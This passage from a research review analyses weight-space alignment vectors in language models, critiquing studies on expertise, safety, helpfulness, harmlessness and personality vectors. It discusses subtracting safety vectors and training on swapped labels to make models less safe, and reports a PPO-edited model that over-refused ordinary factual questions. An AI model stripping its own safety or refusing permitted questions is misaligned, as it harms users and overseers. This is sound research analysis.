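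predicted logits = logits with a + logits with b − base logits

They then divided the distance between the predicted and actual next-token probabilities by the distance the model had moved from the base. Zero means that the effects add perfectly. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using code prompts and vectors scaled to the same length, the results were:

| Vector combined with a code vector | Interaction (%) |
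|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 |
| Maths | 2.5 |
| Safety | 8.5 |
| Code, from another training run | 9.3 |

Interaction was strongest for the most closely related vectors. The last figure, for two code vectors, partly reflects curvature, because adding them means going about twice as far in much the same direction. The medical, financial and legal vectors come from parallel datasets, so they should be near the high end of this scale. Shahriar and colleagues likewise suggest that controlling several fields at once is difficult because the vectors generalise too broadly.

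### Transfer to a safety-trained model

The expertise vectors interfered much less with safety training than with one another. Shahriar and colleagues added the expertise vectors calculated from the original base model to a version of that model safety-trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. As the coefficient on the medical vector went from −1 to 1, the expert share in medicine varied by 81 points and the safe share by 11. They conclude that the vectors transfer to models aligned on other, "orthogonally aligned" objectives.

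A safety-trained model is the base model plus a safety vector, so this experiment is also a combination of two vectors:

θ_new = θ_base + θ_safety + λθ_medical

The vector still controls expertise from this new starting point, which is good evidence that its effect doesn't depend on the exact weights of the original model. The evidence that safety is unaffected is weaker, because the safe response's lead could shrink a great deal before the safe share moved. And 11 points is more than the 9 points by which the legal vector lowered the original model's safe share. The caption of the 2026 figure also describes safety as stable only from −1 to 0.7, while the text refers to the whole range from −1 to 1.

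### Subtracting the safety vector

For the safety vector, Shahriar and colleagues trained Mistral on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which the preferred response was labelled safe and the rejected one unsafe. The base model ranked the safe response higher in 53% of pairs. (The figure was 58% in the spill-over tests, presumably because they used a different sample.) The share rose as λ increased, reaching 93% at λ = 1. When λ was negative, the scores became "inconsistent and mixed", and the model never became fully unsafe.

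This is a better test of reversal than expertise was, because a model that starts near 50% has as much room to move down as up. In the image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had helped most. The safety vector raised its target score by 40 points, about twice as much as any of the expertise vectors, but it was the only one that failed to reverse. The comparison is not quite fair because the expertise vectors had less room to improve.

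Shahriar and colleagues point to the data. Their expertise responses had three levels, whereas they say PKU-SafeRLHF "lacks any specific gradation in safety levels". But the dataset that Ji and colleagues describe grades unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-term and people can recover from it without outside help, while severe harm often affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Shahriar and colleagues may have used a release without these labels, since the 2026 version of their paper cites the paper on an earlier, related dataset. Either way, their training pairs used only the labels safe and unsafe.

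Missing levels could explain a lack of recognisable intermediate behaviour, but they don't convincingly explain a lack of reversal. Reversal only requires moving from one end of the scale to the other, and a pair of safe and unsafe responses already defines both ends. The same ungraded data also produced a progressive rise above zero.

Curvature, the second-order term that has the same sign whether one adds or subtracts a vector, could explain the pattern. A simple model can be used to estimate how much curvature this would require. The model assumes that the lead, meaning the safe response's score minus the unsafe one's, follows a bell curve across pairs and that the vector shifts every lead equally. Going from 53% to 93% then requires a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. In the table, the linear vector shifts the leads by 1.4λ standard deviations and the curved one by 0.7λ + 0.7λ².

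| λ | Linear vector: safe (%) | Curved vector: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 53 |
| −0.5 | 27 | 46 |
| −0.25 | 39 | 48 |
| 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 93 |

The curved vector gives much the same results as the linear one at strengths above zero, but below zero the safe share stays close to 50%. With some sampling noise, those results would look inconsistent and mixed. The calculation shows only that curvature is enough to produce this pattern, and the paper doesn't report the scores needed to measure the curvature. General damage to the model would give similar results, because a model that can no longer tell the two responses apart should also end up near 50%.

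Another possible cause is that the model was trained only towards safe responses, never towards unsafe ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the expertise vectors also came from training in one direction, and subtracting them did reverse the model's behaviour. How much the rejected responses have in common may matter more. Avoidant responses all do much the same thing in similar words, so subtracting an expertise vector pushes the model towards one well-defined behaviour. Unsafe responses vary much more. Ji and colleagues sort them into 19 categories, from copyright issues to human trafficking. The model could learn what safe responses share, such as warnings, without learning much about what makes the others unsafe. Subtracting the vector would then mostly remove caution, and a model that prefers the safe response in only 53% of pairs may have little caution to remove.

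*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It compares the main directions of the weight changes from training on safe responses, harmful responses and maths problems. The changes from safety training overlapped more with those from maths than with those from harmful responses. The measure ignores signs, so it would have counted exact opposites as a complete overlap. Learning to give harmful answers is evidently not safety training in reverse, so there is little reason to expect subtracting the safety vector to imitate training on harmful responses.

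Some harmlessness vectors do reverse, though. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built theirs from models trained in opposite directions, in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. The safety vector's failure to reverse is therefore more likely due to its one-sided training than to anything about safety itself.

### Safety and other abilities

Shahriar and colleagues did not test whether the safety vector affects knowledge or reasoning, but other researchers have found that safety training in general can. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model safer but lowered its reasoning scores. Training on a refined version of the data preserved its reasoning ability with comparable or better safety, so at least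 part of the loss came from the training examples rather than from safety itself.

Safety vectors can have a similar drawback. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested them on models that had lost much of their safety when fine-tuned to classify texts by topic. They compared adding a whole safety vector with adding only a low-rank part, which is confined to relatively few directions. The table shows classification accuracy.

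| Model and task | No safety vector (%) | Whole vector (%) | Low-rank part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | 63 | 25 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG's News | 86 | 69 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | 68 | 63 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG's News | 91 | 92 | 92 |

The whole vector seriously harmed Llama but barely harmed Qwen, so a safety vector's specificity can depend heavily on the model. The low-rank part preserved accuracy in both. It also restored safety better in the worst case. After the Yahoo Answers training, Llama refused 99% to 100% of harmful requests on three benchmarks with the low-rank part, compared with 33% to 86% with the whole vector.

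Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a few directions of its own, separate from general abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the main directions of alignment and safety training are generally influential rather than specific to safety. Across five Llama and Qwen models, they found that these directions amplified whatever the model learned next. Restricting later training to them, instead of to random directions, preserved more of the benefit of maths training and more of the harm of harmful training. Their results held when the safety training used DPO.

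The two papers may not conflict, because Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions in the weight changes, while Zhou and colleagues chose directions based on how the model processes harmful requests. The largest part of a safety vector could therefore be general while a smaller part is fairly specific. The overlap may also be modest in activations, where *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that the directions for correct reasoning and for safety pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.13 in magnitude.

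A test's prompts also affect whether it detects interference. Zhu and colleagues found that a code vector interacted more with a safety vector than with a maths vector, by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts but only 0.1 on maths prompts. On a public set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. With the same prompts, it fell to 0.3 in the template used to train the vectors but was 12.5 in a template not used in training. A spill-over test that uses only the training format could therefore miss most of the interference.

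## Vectors from opposite preferences

The safety vector that failed to reverse came from a model trained only towards safe responses. Liang and colleagues, who presented their method at the EACL conference in March 2026, also trained models towards unsafe responses. They subtracted one model's weights from the other's to get a contrastive vector, which changed behaviour in both directions. With both training runs, researchers can also measure how closely the vector from one run resembles the negative of the vector from the other.

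### Training with swapped labels

The base models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned to follow instructions. The preference data were about 74,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with its separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of these two preferences, they trained one model with DPO on the original labels and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Write θ₊ for the weights from the original labels and θ₋ for those from the swapped labels. Each run gives an ordinary alignment vector, and the contrastive vector φ is the difference between the two:

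φ₊ = θ₊ − θ_base

φ₋ = θ₋ − θ_base

φ = θ₊ − θ₋ = φ₊ − φ₋

With a contrastive vector, unlike an ordinary one, λ = 1 gives weights that neither run produced, so the result is informative. The coefficients closest to the trained models are 0.5 and −0.5:

θ_base + ½φ = θ₊ − ½(φ₊ + φ₋)

θ_base − ½φ = θ₋ − ½(φ₊ + φ₋)

The models at +0.5 and −0.5 are the two trained models with the average of their vectors removed. If that average is small, unhelpful or harmful behaviour at −0.5 mostly confirms that training on swapped labels worked. This makes reversal less surprising here than for the expertise vectors, which came from training in one direction only.

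### Results across the grid

Liang and colleagues added both contrastive vectors to Llama-3.1-8B, setting each coefficient to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They scored the 25 resulting models with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Both scores changed smoothly in the intended directions, and negative coefficients had the opposite effect to positive ones.

A damaged model could become less helpful, so the fall in helpfulness below zero is weak evidence of reversal. The fall in harmlessness is better evidence, because gibberish is rarely harmful. The only check on general abilities was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Scores held up while the coefficients stayed "within reasonable ranges", but the test doesn't measure fluency. Liang and colleagues also report no results for a random vector of the same length.

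A finer grid, from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, showed mild trade-offs, since raising one coefficient did not always improve the other score. When the two coefficients were equal, the scores peaked with both coefficients near 1.

The two scoring models came from the *Safe RLHF* (2023) project and, like the vectors, were trained on the training portion of PKU-SafeRLHF. If the labels favour some irrelevant feature, such as a cautious tone, the vectors could produce more of it and the scoring models could give it higher scores. In the earlier *Safe RLHF* data, annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. Ji and colleagues later used humans and AI together to label PKU-SafeRLHF, which they say made the labels more consistent. They also found that reward and cost models trained on the dataset ranked responses much as human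 judges did.

The harmlessness label is also relative. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from the dataset, and it classed 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe. Training on all the pairs, as Liang and colleagues did, therefore often means preferring a harmful response to a more harmful one. Shahriar and colleagues avoided this by using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Even so, the vectors raised Llama-3.2-3B's average harmlessness score, as measured by the cost model, from −2.27 to 3.59. Zero on this scale is meant to separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

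Volunteers provided a more independent measure by ranking answers from four methods. Models edited with the contrastive vectors won 78% of the pairwise comparisons on helpfulness, against 52% for the next best method. On harmlessness they won 52%, against 59% for the best method. These comparisons used a coefficient of 1, so the evidence for smooth control across the grid still comes from the two scoring models.

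### How opposite are the two runs?

Liang and colleagues measured cosine similarities between φ₊ and φ₋ ranging from −0.47 to −0.71. If swapping the labels simply reversed the effect of training, φ₋ would equal −φ₊ and the similarity would be −1. Two unrelated vectors with billions of entries would have a similarity near 0, so the vectors from the two runs clearly oppose each other, but only partially.

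To see what the cosine implies, split each vector into a shared part s and an opposed part d:

s = ½(φ₊ + φ₋) and d = ½(φ₊ − φ₋)

φ₊ = s + d and φ₋ = s − d

Subtracting φ₋ from φ₊ cancels s and leaves the contrastive vector, 2d. If φ₊ and φ₋ have the same length, the shared part s and the opposed part d are perpendicular. In that case, if the cosine between φ₊ and φ₋ is c, the shared part accounts for (1 + c)/2 of each vector's squared length, and the contrastive vector is √(2(1 − c)) times as long as either of them. The last two columns of the table use these formulas.

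| Model | Preference | Cosine of φ₊ and φ₋ | Shared part of squared length (%) | Length of φ relative to φ₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpful | −0.652 | 17 | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless | −0.607 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Helpful | −0.711 | 14 | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | −0.677 | 16 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | −0.496 | 25 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless | −0.467 | 27 | 1.71 |

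The equal lengths are an assumption, since Liang and colleagues don't report the vectors' lengths. If φ₋ were 20% longer than φ₊ at a cosine of −0.65, the contrastive vector would be 2.0 times as long as φ₊ instead of 1.8.

Subtracting an ordinary harmlessness vector therefore moves the weights only partly in the direction that training on swapped labels would. The match is worst in Mistral, the family in which Shahriar and colleagues' safety vector also failed to reverse, although they used a different version of Mistral and a different loss, so the comparison is loose. Liang and colleagues did not report the effect of subtracting φ₊ alone. Testing this would show whether the contrastive vector reverses behaviour only because half of it comes from a model trained on the opposite preference.

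### What the two runs share

Chance differences between runs can't explain the shared part. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO vectors trained on the same labels with different random seeds had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, so noise should account for well under 1% of their squared length, while the shared part accounts for 14% to 16%.

Before training, g is zero for every pair, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient of the DPO loss. If both runs start with the same pairs, their first steps are exact opposites, except that the optimiser's weight decay slightly shrinks all weights in both. This suggests that the shared part builds up later, as the weights move far enough for the curvature of the log-probabilities to matter. If the log-probabilities were exactly linear in the weights, the two runs would stay opposite.

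Both runs might learn to make all the training responses less likely. DPO can widen the gap g even while both responses in a pair become less likely. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why this is common. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the training problem that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Under mild conditions, every optimal solution of that version reduces each training response to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. Swapping the labels doesn't change the responses, so both runs would lower the probabilities of the same text. Adding s alone to the base model and measuring those probabilities would test this.

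Both runs could also teach the format of the task. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained small Llama models to answer A or B to moral dilemmas. Each model learned from 3,200 dilemmas about a conflict between two values, chosen from honesty, justice and autonomy. Before training, the models mostly picked the first option whatever the dilemma. After training to put honesty over justice, for example, they chose the honest option in more than 98% of similar dilemmas, but subtracting the resulting vector from the base model produced garbage.

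Agarwal and Choudhury suspected that subtraction had also removed the ability to follow the instructions. To isolate that ability, they averaged the vectors from two models trained on opposite preferences, which is the same calculation as s above. They then removed this direction from the vector they wanted to reverse, subtracted what was left, and added some of the shared part back:

θ_new = θ_base + γ₁s − γ₂φ_pref

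Here φ_pref is the trained vector without its component along s, and γ₁ and γ₂ are coefficients chosen by a search on validation data. The edited 3-billion-parameter models preferred justice to honesty, with equivalent reversals for the other pairs. They reached at least 97% of the accuracy of models trained directly for the reversed preference, except on one pair of values in Hindi, where they reached 85%.

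The shared part could come from a different pair of values, such as justice and autonomy, so reversing a preference for honesty over justice did not require a model trained to prefer justice over honesty. In that respect, this tests reversal more strongly than Liang and colleagues' grid. But the task is also easier, because a model that follows the format and avoids the honest option can only choose the just one, whereas an assistant that stops giving safe answers could do many things besides giving unsafe ones.

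The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that these vectors represent the values themselves. If they did, adding the vector for honesty over justice to the one for justice over autonomy should produce a preference for honesty over autonomy, but the combined models answered almost at random. The angles between the vectors don't fit either. If honesty, justice and autonomy each had a weight direction h, j and a, all perpendicular and equally long, the first vector would be h − j and the second j − a, with an angle of 120° between them. Agarwal and Choudhury found that the preference vectors were nearly perpendicular. Each vector evidently reverses the choice it was trained on but doesn't fit into a common scale of values.

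### Direction or step size

Liang and colleagues argue that subtracting φ₋ improves the vector, and tested this by comparing contrastive vectors with the ordinary vectors φ₊. In both cases they added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors together, each with a coefficient of 1.

| Model | Helpfulness, φ₊ only | Helpfulness, contrastive | Harmlessness, φ₊ only | Harmlessness, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
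| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The contrastive vectors scored higher every time, but they were also 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as the ordinary ones and pointed in much the same direction. Under the equal-length assumption, the cosine between φ and φ₊ is √((1 − c)/2), or about 0.91 when c is −0.65. Some or all of the advantage could come from a bigger step, since scaling an ordinary vector by more than 1 often improved the model in the ExPO experiments.

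The results for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this. The contrastive vector contains exactly twice the opposed part of φ₊, so the gains over the base model would double if the scores rose linearly with the opposed part and did not depend on the shared part. The gain in harmlessness grew by only 38%, from 4.2 points to 5.9, and the gain in helpfulness grew by about 1%. These results could occur even if the contrastive direction were no better than the direction of φ₊.

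A fair comparison would need no further training. A contrastive vector at 0.5 contains the same amount of the opposed part as φ₊ at 1, so the two models differ only by the shared part. The first grid already included 0.5 for both preferences on Llama-3.1-8B, so Liang and colleagues could compare the contrastive model's scores there with 1.45 and 1.27, the scores for φ₊ alone. If removing the shared part helps, the contrastive model should score higher. Comparing the contrastive vector at 1 with φ₊ at 2 would test the same thing at twice the strength.

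The difference in vector length also matters for interpreting the peak in scores near 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, a contrastive coefficient of 1 moves the weights about as far as an ordinary coefficient of 1.84. The peak is therefore well past the trained models, and past the range of coefficients, 1.1 to 1.5, that Zheng and colleagues searched for fully trained open models.

### Overlap between preferences

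The cosine similarity between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors was 0.34 to 0.40. Liang and colleagues think this overlap explains why the two preferences conflicted so little when combined. It also means that subtracting one vector partly subtracts the other, so the two can't be controlled fully independently.

Some of the overlap may come from agreement between the labels. Both vectors are trained on the same pairs of responses, so whenever the more helpful response is also the less harmful one, both runs push the weights the same way. If each pair pushed the weights in an unrelated direction and all pairs counted equally, labels that agreed on 69% of pairs would give a cosine of 0.38. This is only a rough guide, because real pairs have much in common. Counting how often the two labels agree would show whether the explanation is plausible.

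Liang and colleagues also built vectors for psychological counselling (supportive, emotionally aware answers) and for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. The table shows the scores when they added these vectors to Llama-3.2-3B. Each column has its own scoring model, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
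| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Every vector raised the score it was meant to raise, and with all four added the model beat the base model on all four measures. The vectors also often changed other scores. The counselling vector made the model less honest than the base model. The honesty vector raised helpfulness by 0.88, not much less than the 1.14 from the first two vectors together, but that gain disappeared when the counselling vector was also added. If the effects had been additive, helpfulness with all four vectors would have been 1.92 instead of 1.01.

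Liang and colleagues measured interference in the weights themselves by calculating how much the vectors' main directions overlap. Their index rose from 0.41 for two vectors to 1.08 and 1.16 for the two sets of three, and 2.33 for all four. The number of pairs also rose, from one to three to six. Per pair, the index stays between 0.36 and 0.41, so total interference seems to rise because there are more pairs.

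In one example, the model was asked to design escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store. With both the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, it replied that one can't design a game involving cruelty, "simulated or otherwise". With either vector alone, it discussed how players might escape.

### Stability across seeds

Liang and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds, using both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains against a separate reward model. The table shows the average cosine between seeds for Llama-3.1-8B.

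| Method and preference | φ₊ | φ₋ | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpful | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DPO, harmless | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| PPO, helpful | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.257 |
| PPO, harmless | 0.896 | 0.877 | 0.208 |

The DPO vectors are almost identical. In Mistral, the contrastive vectors are slightly less alike, at 0.989 and 0.979. Every run used the same examples and started from the same fine-tuned model, so a new seed probably changed little besides the order of the examples. A new sample of preferences could produce a rather different vector.

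Liang and colleagues also report that the vectors from the three seeds lie mainly along "a single, dominant direction". This follows from the cosines, since three vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.999 between each pair have main components with sizes in the ratio 2.998 to 0.001 to 0.001. It confirms that the runs agree, but doesn't show that helpfulness or harmlessness is a single dimension.

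With PPO, the vectors from individual runs were fairly similar across seeds, but their differences were not. This can happen if training towards a preference and training against it move the weights in nearly the same direction. If r₊ and r₋ are the between-seed cosines for the two kinds of run, x is the cosine between φ₊ and φ₋, and all the vectors are equally long, then

cosine between contrastive vectors = (r₊ + r₋ − 2x) / (2 − 2x)

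This also assumes that x is the same within a seed as between seeds. For DPO and helpfulness, the measured x of −0.711 gives 0.999, which matches the table. For PPO, getting 0.257 requires an x of about +0.86, and the harmlessness figures give the same value. The opposite PPO runs would then share about 93% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting one vector from the other would cancel most of both, so run-to-run noise would make up much more of the contrastive vector.

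A likely reason is in the PPO settings, which include an extra loss with a weight of 16. Ji and colleagues explain that this kind of loss usually trains the model on the earlier instruction data again. If both runs used it, both would have kept training on the same data while their rewards pushed them apart.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Despite this instability, the PPO vectors scored well. On Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, compared with 2.00 and 3.25 for DPO. But they also made the model refuse ordinary questions. On 817 factual questions that needed no refusal, GPT-4o gave the model an average refusal score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the DPO version. The helpfulness score is a poor measure of helpfulness if it was higher for the model that refused harmless questions more often, and this also weakens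 the evidence from the coefficient grid.

The scores seem to come from a single run, so it isn't clear that all three seeds behaved alike. Even if they did, the vectors could share one effective component, while the rest of each vector has little effect. A cosine of 0.257 would leave room for a shared component with about a quarter of the squared length. The results therefore don't establish that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, or that none of them is the representation of the preference.

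Averaging over more seeds would help separate these possibilities. If each vector is a common component plus independent noise, two averages of ten vectors each should have a cosine of about 0.78. Researchers could then test whether the average alone produces the behaviour and whether the leftover parts have no effect. Comparing the PPO vectors with the DPO vectors would also help, because both are supposed to capture the same two preferences.

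Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide clear evidence that two vectors can point in very different directions and still score responses similarly. They studied a reward model that turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, then scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers, using a fixed vector of weights. They fitted a new vector of weights to the preferences of many users. On two datasets, the cosines between the new and original weights were only 0.012 and 0.055, but the scores they gave had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75.

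This is possible because responses vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, the scoring vectors (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.01. If the three numbers describing a response vary independently, with standard deviations of 20, 1 and 1, the first contributes 0.1² × 20² = 4 to the variance of each score. The other number used in each score contributes about 1. The correlation between the two scores is therefore 4/4.99, or 0.80, even though the vectors are almost perpendicular.

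Eldagla and colleagues also tested how stable the weights were. Different seeds gave weights with a cosine of 0.9999, and different splits of the data gave 0.865. When they fitted separate weights to two disjoint halves of the users, the cosine fell to 0.37. Yet the scores from the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.92, and each half's weights predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did. They conclude that the result is stable as a function but not as a vector.

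A language model's output depends on its weights in a far more complicated way than this weighted sum, so the figures don't apply directly to alignment vectors. But the same mismatch is likely, because some weight changes affect the output much more than others of the same size. The cosines in Liang and colleagues' experiments therefore can't show whether two vectors have the same effect or opposite ones. A better test would add each seed's vector to the base model and compare the log-probabilities the resulting models give to the same set of responses.

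## Personality vectors

Liang and colleagues created opposite training runs by swapping the labels on pairs of responses. Personality offers another way to do this, because psychologists measure it on scales with two ends, such as introversion and extraversion. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained a separate model for each end of five such scales, then tested whether subtracting the vector for one end would produce the opposite trait.

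### Ten vectors and a questionnaire

The Big Five traits are openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). For each trait, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues that express a high level of it and another copy on 10,000 that express a low level. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy gave ten vectors. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, because earlier work had found that this imparts personality better than DPO. The vectors therefore don't come from preference training, although the arithmetic is the same.

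Sun and colleagues mainly measured personality with the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 items that people normally answer by rating themselves from 1 to 5. Language models often give unreliable ratings of themselves, so the researchers interviewed the model instead, telling it to imagine that it was a real person and asking open questions such as "Are you outgoing, sociable?" GPT-4o then scored the trait from 1 to 5 based on the answers. On a sample of 400 answers, its scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with those of ten human raters, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another.

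### Scaling each trait

Sun and colleagues added each vector to the base model at 20 strengths, with coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between the coefficient and the trait score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with only 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. Scores on AlpacaEval stayed stable at every strength, so the vectors did little damage to instruction following. Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were similar.

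The published graph shows a smooth curve from low agreeableness on the left, through the base model at zero, to high agreeableness on the right. Both halves come from adding vectors with positive coefficients, low-trait vectors on the left and high-trait vectors on the right. The curve therefore doesn't show that subtracting the high-trait vectors reverses their effect.

A correlation above 0.9 is also possible when some steps have more effect than others. A score that rose steadily until λ = 1.2 and then stopped rising would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the coefficient over these 20 values. Most of the range in agreeableness comes from coefficients up to 1. The two fine-tuned models already scored 1.33 and 4.69, and going past them extended the range by only about 0.2 points at each end, partly because the scale stops at 1 and 5.

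The model's text kept changing even where the score could not change much further. With the low-agreeableness vector at strength 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At strength 2, it wrote, "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game."

### Subtracting the vectors

To test reversal, Sun and colleagues subtracted each vector from Llama at full strength. The table gives the questionnaire scores.

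| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

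The paper concludes that subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score and subtracting a low-trait vector raised it. The first claim is right, but the table contradicts the second. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have made the model more open, more conscientious and so on, but all five scores fell below the base model's. Only five of the ten subtractions moved the score in the predicted direction, and whatever lowered the other five scores could also explain much of the drop in these.

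The vectors still contain some information about direction. For every trait, subtracting the high-trait vector gave a lower score than subtracting the low-trait one. On average, the first lowered the score by 1.44 points and the second by 0.55. If both subtractions cause the same general fall, plus a trait effect of equal size but opposite direction, then the general fall is about 1.0 point and the trait effect about 0.45. The same calculation for added vectors gives a trait effect of 1.39, so subtraction affected the trait itself only about a third as much as addition did.

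The general fall in scores probably comes from disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which appeared in the answers after subtraction even though the prompt told the model to imagine being a real person. GPT-4o's instructions defined a score of 1 as not having the trait at all and 3 as neutral, so an answer with such a disclaimer could easily score low on both neuroticism and extraversion. Subtracting the high-extraversion vector even gave a lower score (1.35) than training the model to be introverted (1.95). Scoring only the answers without disclaimers would show how much of the fall remains.

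Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction also removes some general ability to hold a conversation, because all ten vectors share a broad subspace. They infer this overlap from the vectors' cosine similarities with one another, which are above 0.3. If the vectors for high and low extraversion contained only extraversion, they should point in nearly opposite directions. Even Liang and colleagues' vectors from swapped labels had clearly negative cosines.

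If the high-trait and low-trait vectors have a positive cosine, subtracting the high-trait vector from the base model moves the weights away from the low-trait model. For example, if the two vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.3, the base model is one vector length from the low-trait model, and the model after subtraction is about 1.6 lengths from it. Behaviour need not follow distance in weights, but there is little reason to expect this subtraction to have the same effect as low-trait training.

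The shared component of the vectors may be a tendency to chat like a person, since all ten models learned from the same kind of dialogue. Subtracting it would make the model sound more like an AI system, which is consistent with the disclaimers. Agarwal and Choudhury handled a similar problem by removing the shared component before subtracting. Sun and colleagues could do the same without more training, or make a contrastive vector by subtracting each low-trait vector from its high-trait partner.

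### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues also built models with a full personality by adding five vectors, one for each trait. They tried all 32 combinations of high and low traits with coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They went no higher because instruction-following got worse when the five coefficients added up to more than 2.

As a second measure, they asked each model to introduce itself in 300 words and used the program LIWC to count words in categories such as positive tone and achievement. The table shows the correlation between a trait's intended level and each measure, averaged across the five traits. DaRE reduces interference by randomly setting some of a vector's entries to zero (half of them here) and scaling up the rest. The prompting rows replace the vectors with adjectives that describe the personality.

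| Model and method | Questionnaire | Word use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, vectors added | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama, vectors added with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Llama, prompting | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, vectors added | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, vectors added with DaRE | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, prompting | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation, from above 0.9 with single vectors, to interference between overlapping vectors. The improvement with DaRE supports this. However, the coefficients here only go up to 0.4, compared with 2.0 for single vectors, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference. Recalculating the single-vector correlations over the same narrow range would separate the two causes.

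Which method is better also depends on the measure. On the questionnaire, prompting clearly beat the vectors in Llama, but on word use the vectors with DaRE did about as well as prompting. Prompting may have an advantage on the questionnaire because a model with a list of adjectives in its prompt can repeat them when asked about its personality.

The word-use measure also has problems. Each trait's score is the average of five word categories, and the paper's formula adds all five, including negative emotion for agreeableness and words that express certainty for neuroticism. If the researchers applied the formula as written, a model that became more agreeable and stopped using negative words would lose agreeableness points for doing so. The correlations of 0.18 to 0.30 may therefore reflect flaws in the measure as much as the effects of the vectors.

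### A trait or an imitation of one

Both measures depend on what a model writes about itself, and a model can describe itself as extraverted without otherwise behaving differently. Sun and colleagues told the model to imagine being a person, which asks for a kind of imitation. A good imitation may be enough for controlling a chatbot's tone. Showing that a vector represents agreeableness requires more evidence, such as a change in how readily the model gives in to a user who is wrong.

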